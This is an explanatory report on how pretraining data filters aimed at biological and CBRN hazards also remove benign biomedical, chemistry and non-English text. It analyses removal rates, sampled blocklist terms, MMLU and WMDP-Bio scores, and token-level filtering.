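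The length of the training run is weak evidence of how much text was removed. The team trained every model on the same number of tokens, so models with filtered data made up the shortfall by training for "slightly more than one epoch", or full pass through the data. A loss of 42 billion tokens would require 1.09 passes over the remaining text, and a loss of 84 billion would require 1.2. "Slightly more" fits 1.09 better, though it could describe either.

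The weak filter removed 4.4 million documents from the annealing corpus, a published share of 4.96%. The share of tokens removed depends on the documents' sources. The removed documents would total 1.6 billion tokens if they were all academic entries of average length, and 5.4 billion if they were all web pages of average length. The filter could therefore have removed about 3% to 11% of the corpus's tokens. This range doesn't account for the filter's tendency to catch longer documents.

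The two measures also track different things, and neither shows how much knowledge the corpus loses. Removing a short abstract barely changes the token count, even if it was the only text in the corpus on a rare disease. A single textbook can add 100,000 tokens to the loss while most of its facts remain in other documents.

### Rates from other filters

Other experiments also report removal rates, but the researchers chose most of these rates themselves. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* targets medicine, and one of its experiments varies the filter's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. The medical filter in *DETER* (2026), an experiment on making models resist retraining, removes 20% of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. That is more than twice the share that the O'Brien team's blocklist removed from its web corpus.

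These rates can't be used to estimate how much benign text a weapons filter would remove. Medicine is a large subject and common on educational pages, so even a perfect medical filter would remove a lot of text. High precision is also easier to reach with a medical filter, because medical text makes up much more of the corpus. If 15% of a corpus is medical, a filter with 98% recall and a 7.5% false positive rate has a precision of about 70%, compared with 11% when the target makes up 1%.

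Filters for protein data avoid most of the labelling problem. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The database records which organism each protein comes from, so they could count exactly how many entries each filter removed. Their narrowest training filter excluded proteins from viruses that infect humans. A wider one excluded proteins from all viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and a still wider one excluded all viral proteins, including those from viruses that infect only bacteria. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

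Almost all the benign loss here comes from where the researchers draw the boundary, and anyone can see how large that loss is. This is also true, at least roughly, of some models in use. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data of Evo 2, a genome model, excludes the viruses that infect complex organisms, and that the training data of ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Because these rules are simple, outsiders can estimate what was left out.

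OpenAI, Google and Meta publish no removal rate for their hazard filters. The closest they come is OpenAI's halving of several biology datasets, which did not involve a hazard filter. Chen and colleagues also give no removal rate for the filter they tested, and outsiders cannot work it out from the size of the training sets. Chen and colleagues topped up the filtered set to match the unfiltered one, so the two would be the same size whether the filter had removed 0.1% of the documents or 10%.

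## Which fields and sources lose the most

An overall removal rate averages over every subject in a corpus, so it doesn't show how much biology was lost. O'Brien and colleagues give a breakdown by source, but not by scientific field, of the documents their filters removed from the annealing corpus. The closest they come to evidence on fields is a set of removed documents and a random sample of their blocklist terms.

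### Removals by source

The annealing corpus drew on six sources. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, supplied the academic entries, and DCLM, a collection of English web pages, the general web text. StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, FLAN is a set of instruction exercises, and Camel is a set of science questions with machine-written answers. The last column of the table gives O'Brien and colleagues' impressions from reading several randomly sampled documents.

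| Source | Documents | Share of corpus documents | Typical removed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar | 31.1 million | 35% | Biomedical, public-health and virology papers |
| FLAN | 28.6 million | 32% | Translation exercises, a summary of an article on Ebola |
| DCLM | 20.5 million | 23% | Scientific papers, non-technical pages on the effects of COVID-19 |
| Wikipedia | 6.2 million | 7% | Pages on drugs and antimicrobial resistance, non-technical pages on pandemics |
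| StackExchange | 2.5 million | 3% | Mostly false positives |
| Camel | 60,000 | 0.07% | Mostly biology related to the target |

A source can lose nearly all its documents and still account for a tiny share of all removals. Even if the blocklist and classifier had removed every document from Camel, that source would account for only 1.4% of the 4.4 million documents they removed from the annealing corpus. A large source can make up most of the removals after losing only a few percent of its documents.

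Papers seem to make up most of the removed documents and to be removed at a higher rate than other text. O'Brien and colleagues write in their text that the vast majority of the removed documents came from Semantic Scholar, but their chart caption attributes that majority to papers and web pages together. If papers alone made up more than half, the two-stage filter removed 7% to 14% of all papers and less than 4% of everything else, and the blocklist alone removed 13% to 27% of papers. If the caption is more accurate, the true shares of papers removed could be below these ranges.

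The papers come from many disciplines, so biomedicine must have lost a larger share than papers in general. As a hypothetical illustration, if a third of the papers were biomedical and the two-stage filter removed no others, it would have removed between 21% and 43% of the biomedical papers.

Papers make up most of the removed documents only in the annealing stage. The pretraining corpus consisted entirely of web pages, so web pages made up at least 89% of the 38.9 million documents removed across both stages for the model with the two-stage annealing filter.

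### Why the filters agree on papers but not on StackExchange

The "strong" filter is a blocklist, and the "weak" filter adds a classifier that can clear documents the blocklist flags. The weak filter can therefore remove only documents that the strong one also removes, and the two disagree more on a source when the classifier clears more of its flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues report high agreement on papers and web pages, and high disagreement on StackExchange.

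The classifier's confirmation rate for papers and web pages is probably too low to call "high". Across the whole annealing corpus, the classifier confirmed only 53% of the blocklist's removals. If papers and web pages made up 80% of those removals, it confirmed at most 66% of the papers and web pages removed. The chart's logarithmic scale makes the gap between removals and confirmed removals look small.

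O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the sources differ because most of the StackExchange documents were false positives, which the classifier could recognise and return to the corpus. This is plausible, since nearly all of the classifier's original target examples were scientific papers, and a programmer's question doesn't read like one. The classifier had little basis for clearing benign papers about pathogens, because they resembled the target examples and it had seen few of them.

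Both filters learned from the same two collections of papers and could easily share a mistake, so their agreement on papers is poor evidence that the removals were correct. Their agreement on web pages is more surprising, because Llama had labeled 89% of a large sample of flagged pages as off target. The most likely explanation is the classifier's very low threshold.

### Twelve removed documents

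O'Brien and colleagues print twelve removed documents, which the table sorts by kind of benign loss. A document counts as dual-use if it would help someone make, alter or spread a harmful agent, and as unrelated if it isn't about biology or medicine.

| Source | Removed document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar | Review of whether microbes help cause Crohn's disease | Harmless biomedical |
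| Semantic Scholar | Study of microRNAs in patients with hepatitis B | Harmless biomedical |
| DCLM | Report on immune cells in lung-transplant rejection | Harmless biomedical |
| DCLM | News item on oil prices during the Omicron wave | Unrelated |
| Wikipedia | 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament | Unrelated |
| Wikipedia | Combination antibiotics | Harmless biomedical |
| StackExchange | Question on "doublets", two cells that a sequencing machine reads as one | Harmless biomedical |
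| StackExchange | Question on protecting compiled code | Unrelated |
| FLAN | English-to-French translation exercises | Unrelated |
| FLAN | Summary of a popular article on deadly viruses | Harmless biomedical |
| Camel | Method for linking protein levels to the progress of prostate cancer | Harmless biomedical |
| Camel | Ways to modify amoxicillin against resistant bacteria | Harmless biomedical |

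None of the twelve counts as dual-use text. The amoxicillin answer comes closest because it mentions how bacteria resist antibiotics, but it does so at textbook level, and everything it proposes is meant to make the drug work again. The article on deadly viruses ranks them by how many people they kill, as newspapers often do during an outbreak.

Three of the eight biomedical documents don't concern an infection. The lung-transplant report describes mice that lacked BLT1, a receptor that helps draw immune cells into the airways. These mice were less likely to develop an obstructed airway after a transplant, so a drug that blocks the receptor might help patients. The prostate cancer answer lists generic steps for data analysis (collect, clean, select, correlate, validate) and doesn't mention a microbe. It also fits badly with the researchers' impression that most of the documents removed from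 Camel were related to the target.

Two documents per source can show that a kind of mistake happens, but they say very little about how often. If a share $p$ of the papers that the filter removed were dual-use, the chance that neither of two random papers would be is

$$(1-p)^2$$

If 78% of the removed papers were dual-use, the chance that two sampled papers would both be harmless would still be about 5%. Finding two harmless papers therefore doesn't rule out, at the usual 5% threshold, that three quarters of all the removed papers are dual-use. Pooling the twelve documents narrows the range. If none of them is dual-use, the average dual-use share across the six sources is probably below 22%. That average weights every source equally, and a biosecurity specialist might classify some of the documents differently.

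### One hundred blocklist terms by field

The random sample of 100 blocklist terms is better evidence on which fields are affected, because it comes from a known total of 6,178. The table below counts each term once, under the field it most directly belongs to. A named disease or treatment counts as medicine even if its name includes a virus, and a virus built to deliver genes counts as a gene-therapy vector. Tests for infection and tools for tracking outbreaks count as diagnostics and surveillance. Laboratory methods include reagents, cell lines, laboratory animals, kits and software. The last row holds terms from other parts of biology and terms too vague to place.

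| Field | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22 | filoviruses, viral assembly |
| General laboratory methods | 22 | firefly luciferase, in situ hybridisation |
| Immunology | 16 | complement activation, neutrophil degranulation |
| Diseases and treatments | 11 | microcephaly, elvitegravir (an HIV drug) |
| Diagnostics and surveillance | 7 | virological surveillance, gisaid database |
| Gene-therapy vectors | 4 | aav2/8, raav2/6 |
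| Vaccines | 1 | inactivated vaccine |
| Other or unclear | 17 | hematopoiesis, aedes albopictus (a mosquito) |

Fewer than a quarter of the terms name a virus, a part of one or something a virus does. Almost half concern laboratory methods, immunology, or diseases and treatments. A few terms could fit in another category, such as "canarypox virus", which is under virology here although researchers use it mainly as a basis for vaccines. Moving half a dozen terms would not change the general pattern.

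The sample gives rough estimates. The margin of error for virology is about eight percentage points either way, so the full list probably contains between 870 and 1,850 virology terms. The sample included one vaccine term, which is consistent with anywhere from a handful to more than 300 on the full list.

A field's number of terms is also a poor guide to how many documents it loses. One of the "unclear" terms, "kc207813", looks like a database label for a single genetic sequence and probably matches a few papers at most, while "bioinformatics" must match a huge number.

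The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of its terms, so combinations of terms show more clearly which papers could be lost. A paper on kidney transplants would be flagged, without naming a virus, if it mentioned "hla class i" (the proteins that doctors match between donor and patient) and "immunosuppressive therapies". So would a leukaemia paper with "cd10+ b cells" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. A gene-therapy paper could be flagged for "aav2/8" and "firefly luciferase", a glowing protein that shows where a gene has arrived. A national influenza report would need only "virological surveillance" and the "moving epidemic method", a way to detect the start of the flu season. These examples are derived from the published terms and the two-match rule, and the number of such papers the filter removed is unknown.

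### Medical pages and the C4 word list

Filters for offensive language caused a similar problem. C4, a web corpus used to train early language models such as T5, excluded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter to examine what it had removed.

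Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that a blocklist had removed and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law, politics, religion and infant care. The other 69% of pages were not all innocent, since some clusters contained hate speech, and the researchers do not say what share of the pages was medical. They concluded that "the excluded topics aren't straightforward to predict" and recommended against using blocklists on web data.

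C4's word list also removed a disproportionate share of long pages. It removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The average removed page had about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the average page that remained. If the hazard blocklist in the O'Brien study was skewed toward long documents to the same degree, filtering out 8.42% of the pretraining documents would have removed about 23% of the tokens. This comparison is rough because C4's list required one match and the hazard blocklist required two.

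The same study shows that a small average loss can hide a large loss in one kind of text. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English, for an overall loss of 7.6%. A hazard filter could easily remove a similarly disproportionate share of virology text, though the O'Brien team does not report labelling its corpus by field to check.

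*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) warns that word-based rules can easily block medical and legal pages. Its pipeline instead filters pages by their web addresses, using a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score based on the words in each address.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on samples of web text. Three classifiers for toxic language each removed less than 1% of the text, while two filters that keep only text resembling a high-quality source removed between 11% and 45%. Filters with the same purpose also flagged different text. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged.

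Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of people by gender and origin, and found that the word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. They did not count scientific fields, so their study provides no direct evidence about medicine. But the disagreement between filters is a good reason not to assume that another developer's hazard filter removes the same biomedical text as the O'Brien team's.

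The same kind of count is possible for fields if the documents have subject labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) assigns a library-style subject code to each of its 23.6 billion documents, and medicine has its own code. One subset of medical pages that also met requirements for type and accuracy has 235 million documents. A developer could run a hazard filter over such a collection and publish the share of each subject that the filter removed.

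### Chemistry, toxicology and radiation medicine

O'Brien and colleagues' results are almost no help in estimating how much chemistry text is lost to filtering, because their filter targeted biology. They used labelled chemistry and physics texts as non-target examples, which trained the classifier to keep such texts. The amoxicillin answer reads like a chemistry exercise and may well come from the 20,000 chemistry questions in Camel, but one document isn't enough to estimate a loss rate.

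Chen and colleagues targeted chemical, radiological and nuclear content, but neither they nor OpenAI, Google or Meta report how much text was removed from chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology or radiation medicine.

Overlapping vocabulary suggests where the losses would fall. Some pesticides act on the body in much the same way as nerve agents, so a filter for chemical weapons could flag papers on poisoning among farm workers and its treatment. It could also flag papers on some early cancer drugs, which are chemically related to mustard gas. A radiological filter could flag hospital documents about the radioactive sources used to treat tumours. These predictions are based on vocabulary alone, and a well-trained classifier might avoid most of these losses.

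Chemistry text is also lost when researchers deliberately widen a filter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Their weaker filter dropped only the articles that a classifier had labelled as biology. The stricter one also dropped everything labelled medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment, because articles in those fields can contain some biology. Retraining the model to match an unfiltered one on biology took 92 million tokens of biology text with the strict filter and 85 million with the weak one, a difference of 8%. On this measure, the extra protection against retraining seems too small to justify losing three whole fields.

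Filtering out one field can also weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring fields. *DETER* removed medical documents from educational web pages, then measured the trained models' loss on the correct answers to test questions. A higher loss means the model gave those answers a lower probability. Depending on the size of the model, loss rose by 1.24 to 1.39 on medical questions and by 0.30 to 0.49 on biology questions, the closest field that the filter was supposed to spare. On general questions it changed little, by between −0.10 and +0.03. The increase for biology was therefore roughly a quarter to a third of the increase for medicine. The models were small and the filter removed a fifth of the text, so these numbers don't transfer to a weapons filter, but the pattern probably does. For a filter aimed at virology, the nearest fields would include immunology and infectious-disease medicine.

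### Languages other than English

The blocklist terms and the classifier's training text in the O'Brien study are in English, so in other languages the blocklist could flag too few documents and the classifier too many. Most of the blocklist terms won't match a Spanish paper on hepatitis, so the blocklist would tend to miss it. But species names, drug names and codes, such as "ixodes ricinus" (a tick), "elvitegravir" and "aav2/8", are the same in many languages and can still match. The classifier's scores for documents that reach it may mean very little.

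O'Brien and colleagues do not report removal rates by language. Their web corpus was in English, so the experiment could not have shown much about medical writing in other languages.

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a loosely comparable filter, which used a blocklist of whole websites to remove dating sites and other unwanted content rather than weapons content. A site went on the blocklist if more than a small share of its pages contained certain prohibited expressions. The developers deliberately favoured recall over precision and acknowledge that the list therefore includes many harmless sites. Blocking whole sites can be especially damaging for medicine, because a hospital or health ministry could lose all its pages over the wording of a few.

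## What science and medical benchmarks show

Removal rates don't measure how much a model fails to learn, because other documents often contain the same facts. A more direct method is to train one model on filtered text and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text, then give both the same tests. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology, and Chen and colleagues did it for CBRN content in general. Both teams found little or no loss of benign knowledge, but their tests could have missed a large loss in virology or medicine.

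### Scores of the filtered models

The models in the O'Brien study each have 6.9 billion parameters, with the same architecture and training settings. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, whether or not its data was filtered. Any difference in their scores should therefore come from the text or from chance.

The main test of general knowledge was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Two versions of WMDP-Bio tested the target knowledge. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions and excludes those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The "cloze" version has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the options. It scores each possible answer by the probability the model assigns to it.

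| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | MMLU | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92% | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 43.21% | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 44.82% | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 43.91% | 35.25% | 25.74% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 43.16% | 36.75% | 25.19% |
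| Blocklist and classifier at 0.5 | Blocklist and classifier at 0.5 | 44.13% | 38.02% | 29.37% |

The last row comes from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for EleutherAI's unfiltered model. The page lists scores for 15 of the project's 18 models. In the other rows, the classifier used the stricter threshold of 0.0105.

Every filter clearly lowered scores on the target knowledge, in most cases to about chance on the cloze version. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that using the blocklist at both stages slightly lowers MMLU scores, and that adding the classifier during annealing avoids most of this drop.

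MMLU scores in the table don't simply fall as more documents are removed. The filter in the last row removed about 5.7 million documents across both stages, compared with 38.9 million for the model in the third row, yet the last-row model scored 0.7 points lower. Either the extra 33 million documents removed for the third-row model contained very little that MMLU tests, or differences of this size are mostly noise.

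Circuit breaking, another safeguard, retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of the target text. It lowered the unfiltered model's MMLU score to 43.61%, a loss similar to the blocklist's.

### Is a gap of one or two points real?

Part of the noise comes from the choice of questions. Suppose two models answer the same $n$ questions, and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of those questions. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is then roughly

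$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

MMLU has 14,042 test questions. We can't calculate $d$ from the published totals, but if we assume it is a quarter, the margin is 0.8 points. The 1.71-point gap between the unfiltered model and the blocklist model is well outside this margin, and the 0.10-point gap for the model with classifier-reviewed annealing text is well inside it.

But the 0.10-point gap depends on which scores one uses. In another table, O'Brien and colleagues report MMLU scores of 45.70% for the unfiltered model and 44.74% for the same filtered model, a gap of 0.96 points. They don't explain the discrepancy. The unfiltered model's score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, also differs between the tables, by nearly five points. The filtered model's scores hardly change, so the discrepancy seems more likely to come from a different copy or checkpoint of the unfiltered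 model than from different test settings.

The same table reports scores after both models were trained on 98,764 additional multiple-choice documents, to check whether the filtered model was simply unfamiliar with the format. Both models' MMLU scores fell, and the gap between them widened to 1.99 points. This is a single result, but it makes it harder to treat 0.10 as the best estimate of the loss from filtering.

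Random variation in training adds noise that the formula doesn't cover. Two models trained on slightly different text end up with somewhat different abilities, even if the difference in text is irrelevant to the test. Researchers usually measure this noise by repeating the training several times, but the O'Brien team reports one model per combination of filters. Pretraining a model of this size is expensive, and the project's compute contract came to $476,000.

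The scores before annealing suggest how large this noise is. EleutherAI reports that the unfiltered model scored 42.80% on MMLU at that stage, the blocklist model 43.46% and the model with both blocklist and classifier 41.04%. The blocklist model scored highest despite losing the most text, and the model with both filters scored lowest even though it could only lose documents that the blocklist also removed. Lost knowledge can't easily explain this order, so random variation in training can probably shift a score by a point or more.

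The most informative comparisons are between models with the same pretraining filter, which presumably began annealing from the same checkpoint. After blocklist pretraining, annealing on classifier-reviewed text gave an MMLU score 1.61 points higher than annealing on blocklist-filtered text. After pretraining with both filters, the difference was 0.75 points. Both differences are in the same direction, so applying the blocklist to the specialist text used in annealing probably lowers the score by about a point. The published scores are compatible with a loss of anywhere from zero to about two points from annealing on the classifier-reviewed text.

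### Medicine averaged with law and history

The average MMLU score is a poor measure of medical knowledge because most of the benchmark's subjects are unrelated to medicine. O'Brien and colleagues report the overall score and scores for two subsets. One subset covers 53 subjects and is meant to be largely separate from the filtered text. The other covers high-school and college biology, which they describe as relevant but benign knowledge that a model should keep.

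Neither subset includes virology or medical genetics, which the team excluded because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. This is reasonable for showing that a filter spares knowledge outside its target, but these are the two MMLU subjects where losing benign text would probably do the most damage. Both count towards the overall MMLU score, but they are only two of its 57 subjects.

Clinical subjects are in the 53-subject group with law, history and philosophy. Suppose filtering lowers the score by five points in six of them (anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, professional medicine, nutrition and human aging) and has no effect on the other 47. If all subjects count equally, the average falls by

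$$\frac{6\times 5}{53}=0.57\text{ points}$$

Weighting the subjects by their number of questions gives a similar figure, 0.52. A five-point loss across clinical medicine would probably matter to a doctor, but it would change this average by less than the noise.

The model with the blocklist at both stages lost an average of 1.71 points across all 57 subjects. It may have lost 1.71 points in every subject, but the overall score would be the same if the whole loss fell on the six clinical and four biological subjects, at an average of almost ten points each.

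The high-school and college biology results should help to distinguish them, but the paper shows these only in a bar chart without printed values. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects on the general tests in that chart as minor. They make the stronger claim of no apparent net degradation about non-biological abilities.

Even exact values for biology would leave a lot of uncertainty, because each subject has few questions. The table uses the formula above and again assumes that, on a quarter of the questions, exactly one of the two models is right.

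| Test | Questions | Margin of error for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 14,042 | 0.8 points |
| High-school and college biology | 454 | 4.6 points |
| Virology | 166 | 7.6 points |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 9.8 points |

For virology, the score of a single model is about as uncertain. At an accuracy of 45%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{166}}=3.9\text{ points}$$

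so the 95% margin is again 7.6 points. A model that scores 45% is only 20 points above guessing. It could lose seven of those points, more than a third of what it knows beyond guessing, without a statistically significant fall on this test. Including virology in the reported subsets would have been useful, but 166 questions would reveal only a large loss.

O'Brien and colleagues use WMDP-Bio to measure the filter's success, but it is also a more sensitive measure of lost virology than MMLU virology. It has far more questions, and some of them concern ordinary science. One question they print is about an enzyme's role in copying the influenza virus's genome, which is standard textbook material. Another is about why earlier infection with one flu strain partly protects mice against a more lethal one, which matters for vaccine research. A drop of ten to twelve points on the cloze version therefore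 includes some loss of benign knowledge, though nobody can tell how much without sorting the questions by risk.

The team's headline measure of general ability is even less informative about medicine. It averages MMLU, LAMBADA and two tests of common sense, PIQA and HellaSwag. The model with classifier-reviewed annealing text averaged 57.88%, and the unfiltered model averaged 56.05%. Nearly all of this apparent improvement comes from LAMBADA, where the filtered model scored seven points higher. With the unfiltered model's scores from the other table, the improvement shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5.

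### What replaced the removed documents

The classifier-reviewed model also had an advantage over the blocklist model, because O'Brien and colleagues replaced the text removed from its annealing data with flagged documents that the classifier had approved. They did this to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

The model therefore lost some biomedical text and gained other biomedical text. Of the annealing documents that the blocklist flagged, the classifier removed 4.4 million and approved about 3.9 million. O'Brien and colleagues don't say whether the replacements were new documents or additional copies of approved ones. If they were all copies from the annealing corpus, the model would have seen each approved document a little more than twice on average.

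The replacements probably supported the scores on benign biology. Approved documents contain biomedical terms but are unlike the target papers by the classifier's measure, so they are likely closer to general biology than to virology. More text of that kind should help with high-school biology questions, but it can't replace a removed abstract on hepatitis B. The 0.10-point MMLU gap therefore reflects both the removal and the partial compensation from the replacements, and removal alone would probably have produced a larger gap.

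The classifier-reviewed model seems to have kept some general biology knowledge without regaining the target knowledge. The team set aside 405 WMDP-Bio questions because other models could guess the answers from the options, which probably takes a general familiarity with biology. On these questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.33%, the blocklist model 49.14% and the classifier-reviewed model 56.79%. On the other 868 questions, the two filtered models scored about the same, 34.68% and 33.87%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the replacement text from the effect of removing less text.

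A developer who wants to protect biomedical knowledge may well add replacement biology text. But measuring the loss from filtering alone would require either a filtered model trained without that text or an unfiltered model trained with it.

Chen and colleagues also replaced what they removed, by drawing the filtered corpus from a larger pool. If the additional documents came from all subjects in the usual proportions, this would do little for the affected fields. Suppose a filter removes 20% of the virology text and 1% of the corpus as a whole. After topping up, the amount of virology text is

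$$\frac{1-0.20}{1-0.01}=81\%$$

of what it was before, so the field recovers only about one percentage point of its loss. The top-up keeps the corpus the same size, which makes the comparison fair, but most of the new text is about other subjects.

### Anthropic's experiment

At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level, and the 2.9-point drop is a third of that margin.

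The tests for unintended losses covered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, the rest of MMLU's subjects, mathematics, and how well the models predicted prose and computer code. None of these tests showed a significant drop at the chosen threshold. At other thresholds, the mathematics results were noisy, sometimes better than without the filter and sometimes worse.

The chemistry and biology results are the most relevant. Chen and colleagues expected these subjects to be vulnerable because they are close to the weapons content being filtered, and found that aggressive filtering mainly harmed them. At some thresholds, then, a developer who wants to remove more weapons content has to accept some loss in benign science. They plot this trade-off but don't give the numerical scores for benign science.

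A fairly large loss could also be reported as "no significant drop". If the science test consisted of MMLU's high-school and college sections in the two subjects, it had 757 questions, which gives a margin of about 3.6 points by the formula above. If the unfiltered model scored 35%, losing a third of its accuracy above guessing, the same relative loss as on WMDP, would lower its score by 3.3 points, which could still count as insignificant. Averaging over repeated training runs would reduce the noise from training, but not the uncertainty from having only 757 questions.

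The choice of filter may have made the results look slightly better than they would on a fresh test. The MMLU questions that Chen and colleagues used to test benign science were also the source of the harmless synthetic documents on which they had compared classifiers. The chosen classifier had therefore already done well at sparing text that answers these questions. That is little evidence of whether it spares research papers, clinical guidelines or other specialist text, though choosing a classifier this way isn't the same as training it on the test. They also appear to have chosen the threshold after seeing results at several, which tends to favour one where random variation improved the results.

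Still, two teams using different filters, models and targets reached similar conclusions. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomes this agreement but finds it hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results on filtering, and calls for more public research.

### Tests of medical ability

OpenAI filtered the training data for its gpt-oss models and reports their scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. These scores can't isolate the effect of the filter, because OpenAI hasn't released an unfiltered version of the same models. Even if the models score well, they might have scored higher without the filter, and a low score could be due to their size or later training.

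The models from the O'Brien study have the necessary unfiltered counterpart, but they are poorly suited to HealthBench because they often fall into repetition and have had no post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. EleutherAI recommends structured tests for them, and a multiple-choice medical exam would work. Under the same assumption as before, the exam would need about 2,400 questions for a two-point difference to exceed the margin of error, and about 4,900 for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

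Anyone could easily run a coarser check by scoring EleutherAI's released models on MMLU subject by subject. The six clinical subjects together have 1,374 questions, enough to detect a difference of about three points. The scores would show whether the blocklist's 1.71-point loss was concentrated in medicine, though they would still include noise from training.

Results from these models may also understate the loss in stronger ones. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, where OLMo-2, an open model of similar size, scores 67%. If the unfiltered model had learned little specialist medicine, filtering could not lower its scores on that material by much. Larger models trained on more text learn more of the facts that appear in only a few documents, and a filter can easily remove every document that contains such a fact. But the team had made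 the annealing corpus unusually rich in science to raise the WMDP-Bio score, so filtering probably removed more useful biology than it would from a typical corpus.

Tests of recall also don't measure how well a model uses text in its prompt. The team used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget collection. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. The loss may therefore be small for biologists who supply the right paper, but could be large for those who rely on the model to know the literature.

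## Filtering tokens, marking text and other ways to remove less

To remove less benign text, a developer needs to know how much a filter harms what a model learns outside the target topic. The biology experiments measure this poorly, because WMDP-Bio mixes risky topics with textbook virology. Two projects removed medicine from the training data instead and tested whether the models still learned biology. These and several other projects also tried methods that might spare more text than dropping whole documents.

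### Removing medicine and keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show them. Small models learn some medicine if their training text contains enough of it, so the researchers used FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages.

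This design makes spillover fairly easy to see. Rathi and Radford wrote down what counted as medical, trained an unfiltered model to compare with each filtered one, and repeated the comparison at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the models' loss (their average error in predicting the next token) on PubMed articles for medicine and on articles from the preprint server bioRxiv for biology, the nearest field the filter was meant to spare. A perfect filter would raise loss on the PubMed articles and leave it unchanged on the bioRxiv articles.

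The boundary between medical and other text mostly followed the topics of medical exams. Virology, immunology, human physiology and medical genetics counted as medicine, while public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and non-medical genetics did not. Much of the harmless text that a weapons filter might remove was therefore meant to be removed here. A weapons filter would also need a boundary within virology, where the texts on either side are much more alike than a clinical guideline and a paper on plant genetics, so its spillover could well be larger.

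### Labelling and hiding individual tokens

Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of FineWeb-Edu documents contain no medical tokens, and that in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, dropping them would discard non-medical tokens equal to 9% of the corpus. Some of those tokens are the ordinary English of a medical article, so the loss of useful knowledge is probably smaller.

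Token-level filtering hides the medical words and leaves the rest of the document in place. To label individual tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Language models described each feature and judged which descriptions were medical, leaving 600 features. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these very strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so it could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than only the last word.

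Running this procedure on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term depending on context. On educational web pages, its F1 score was 0.894. The document classifier scored higher, at 0.941, but against labels for whole documents, which can be correct for the document and still wrong for half its tokens.

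The researchers tested two ways of hiding a token. If the classifier flags "leishmaniasis" in the sentence "Sand flies breed in soil and transmit leishmaniasis", loss masking lets the model read the word as context for later text, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Token replacement puts a placeholder where the word was, so the model neither reads nor predicts it. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the flagged word from its context. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

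Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given rise in loss on medical text, token filtering raised loss on biology text less than document filtering did. The comparison may slightly favour token filtering, because the researchers used the same token-labelling method to clean the test texts.

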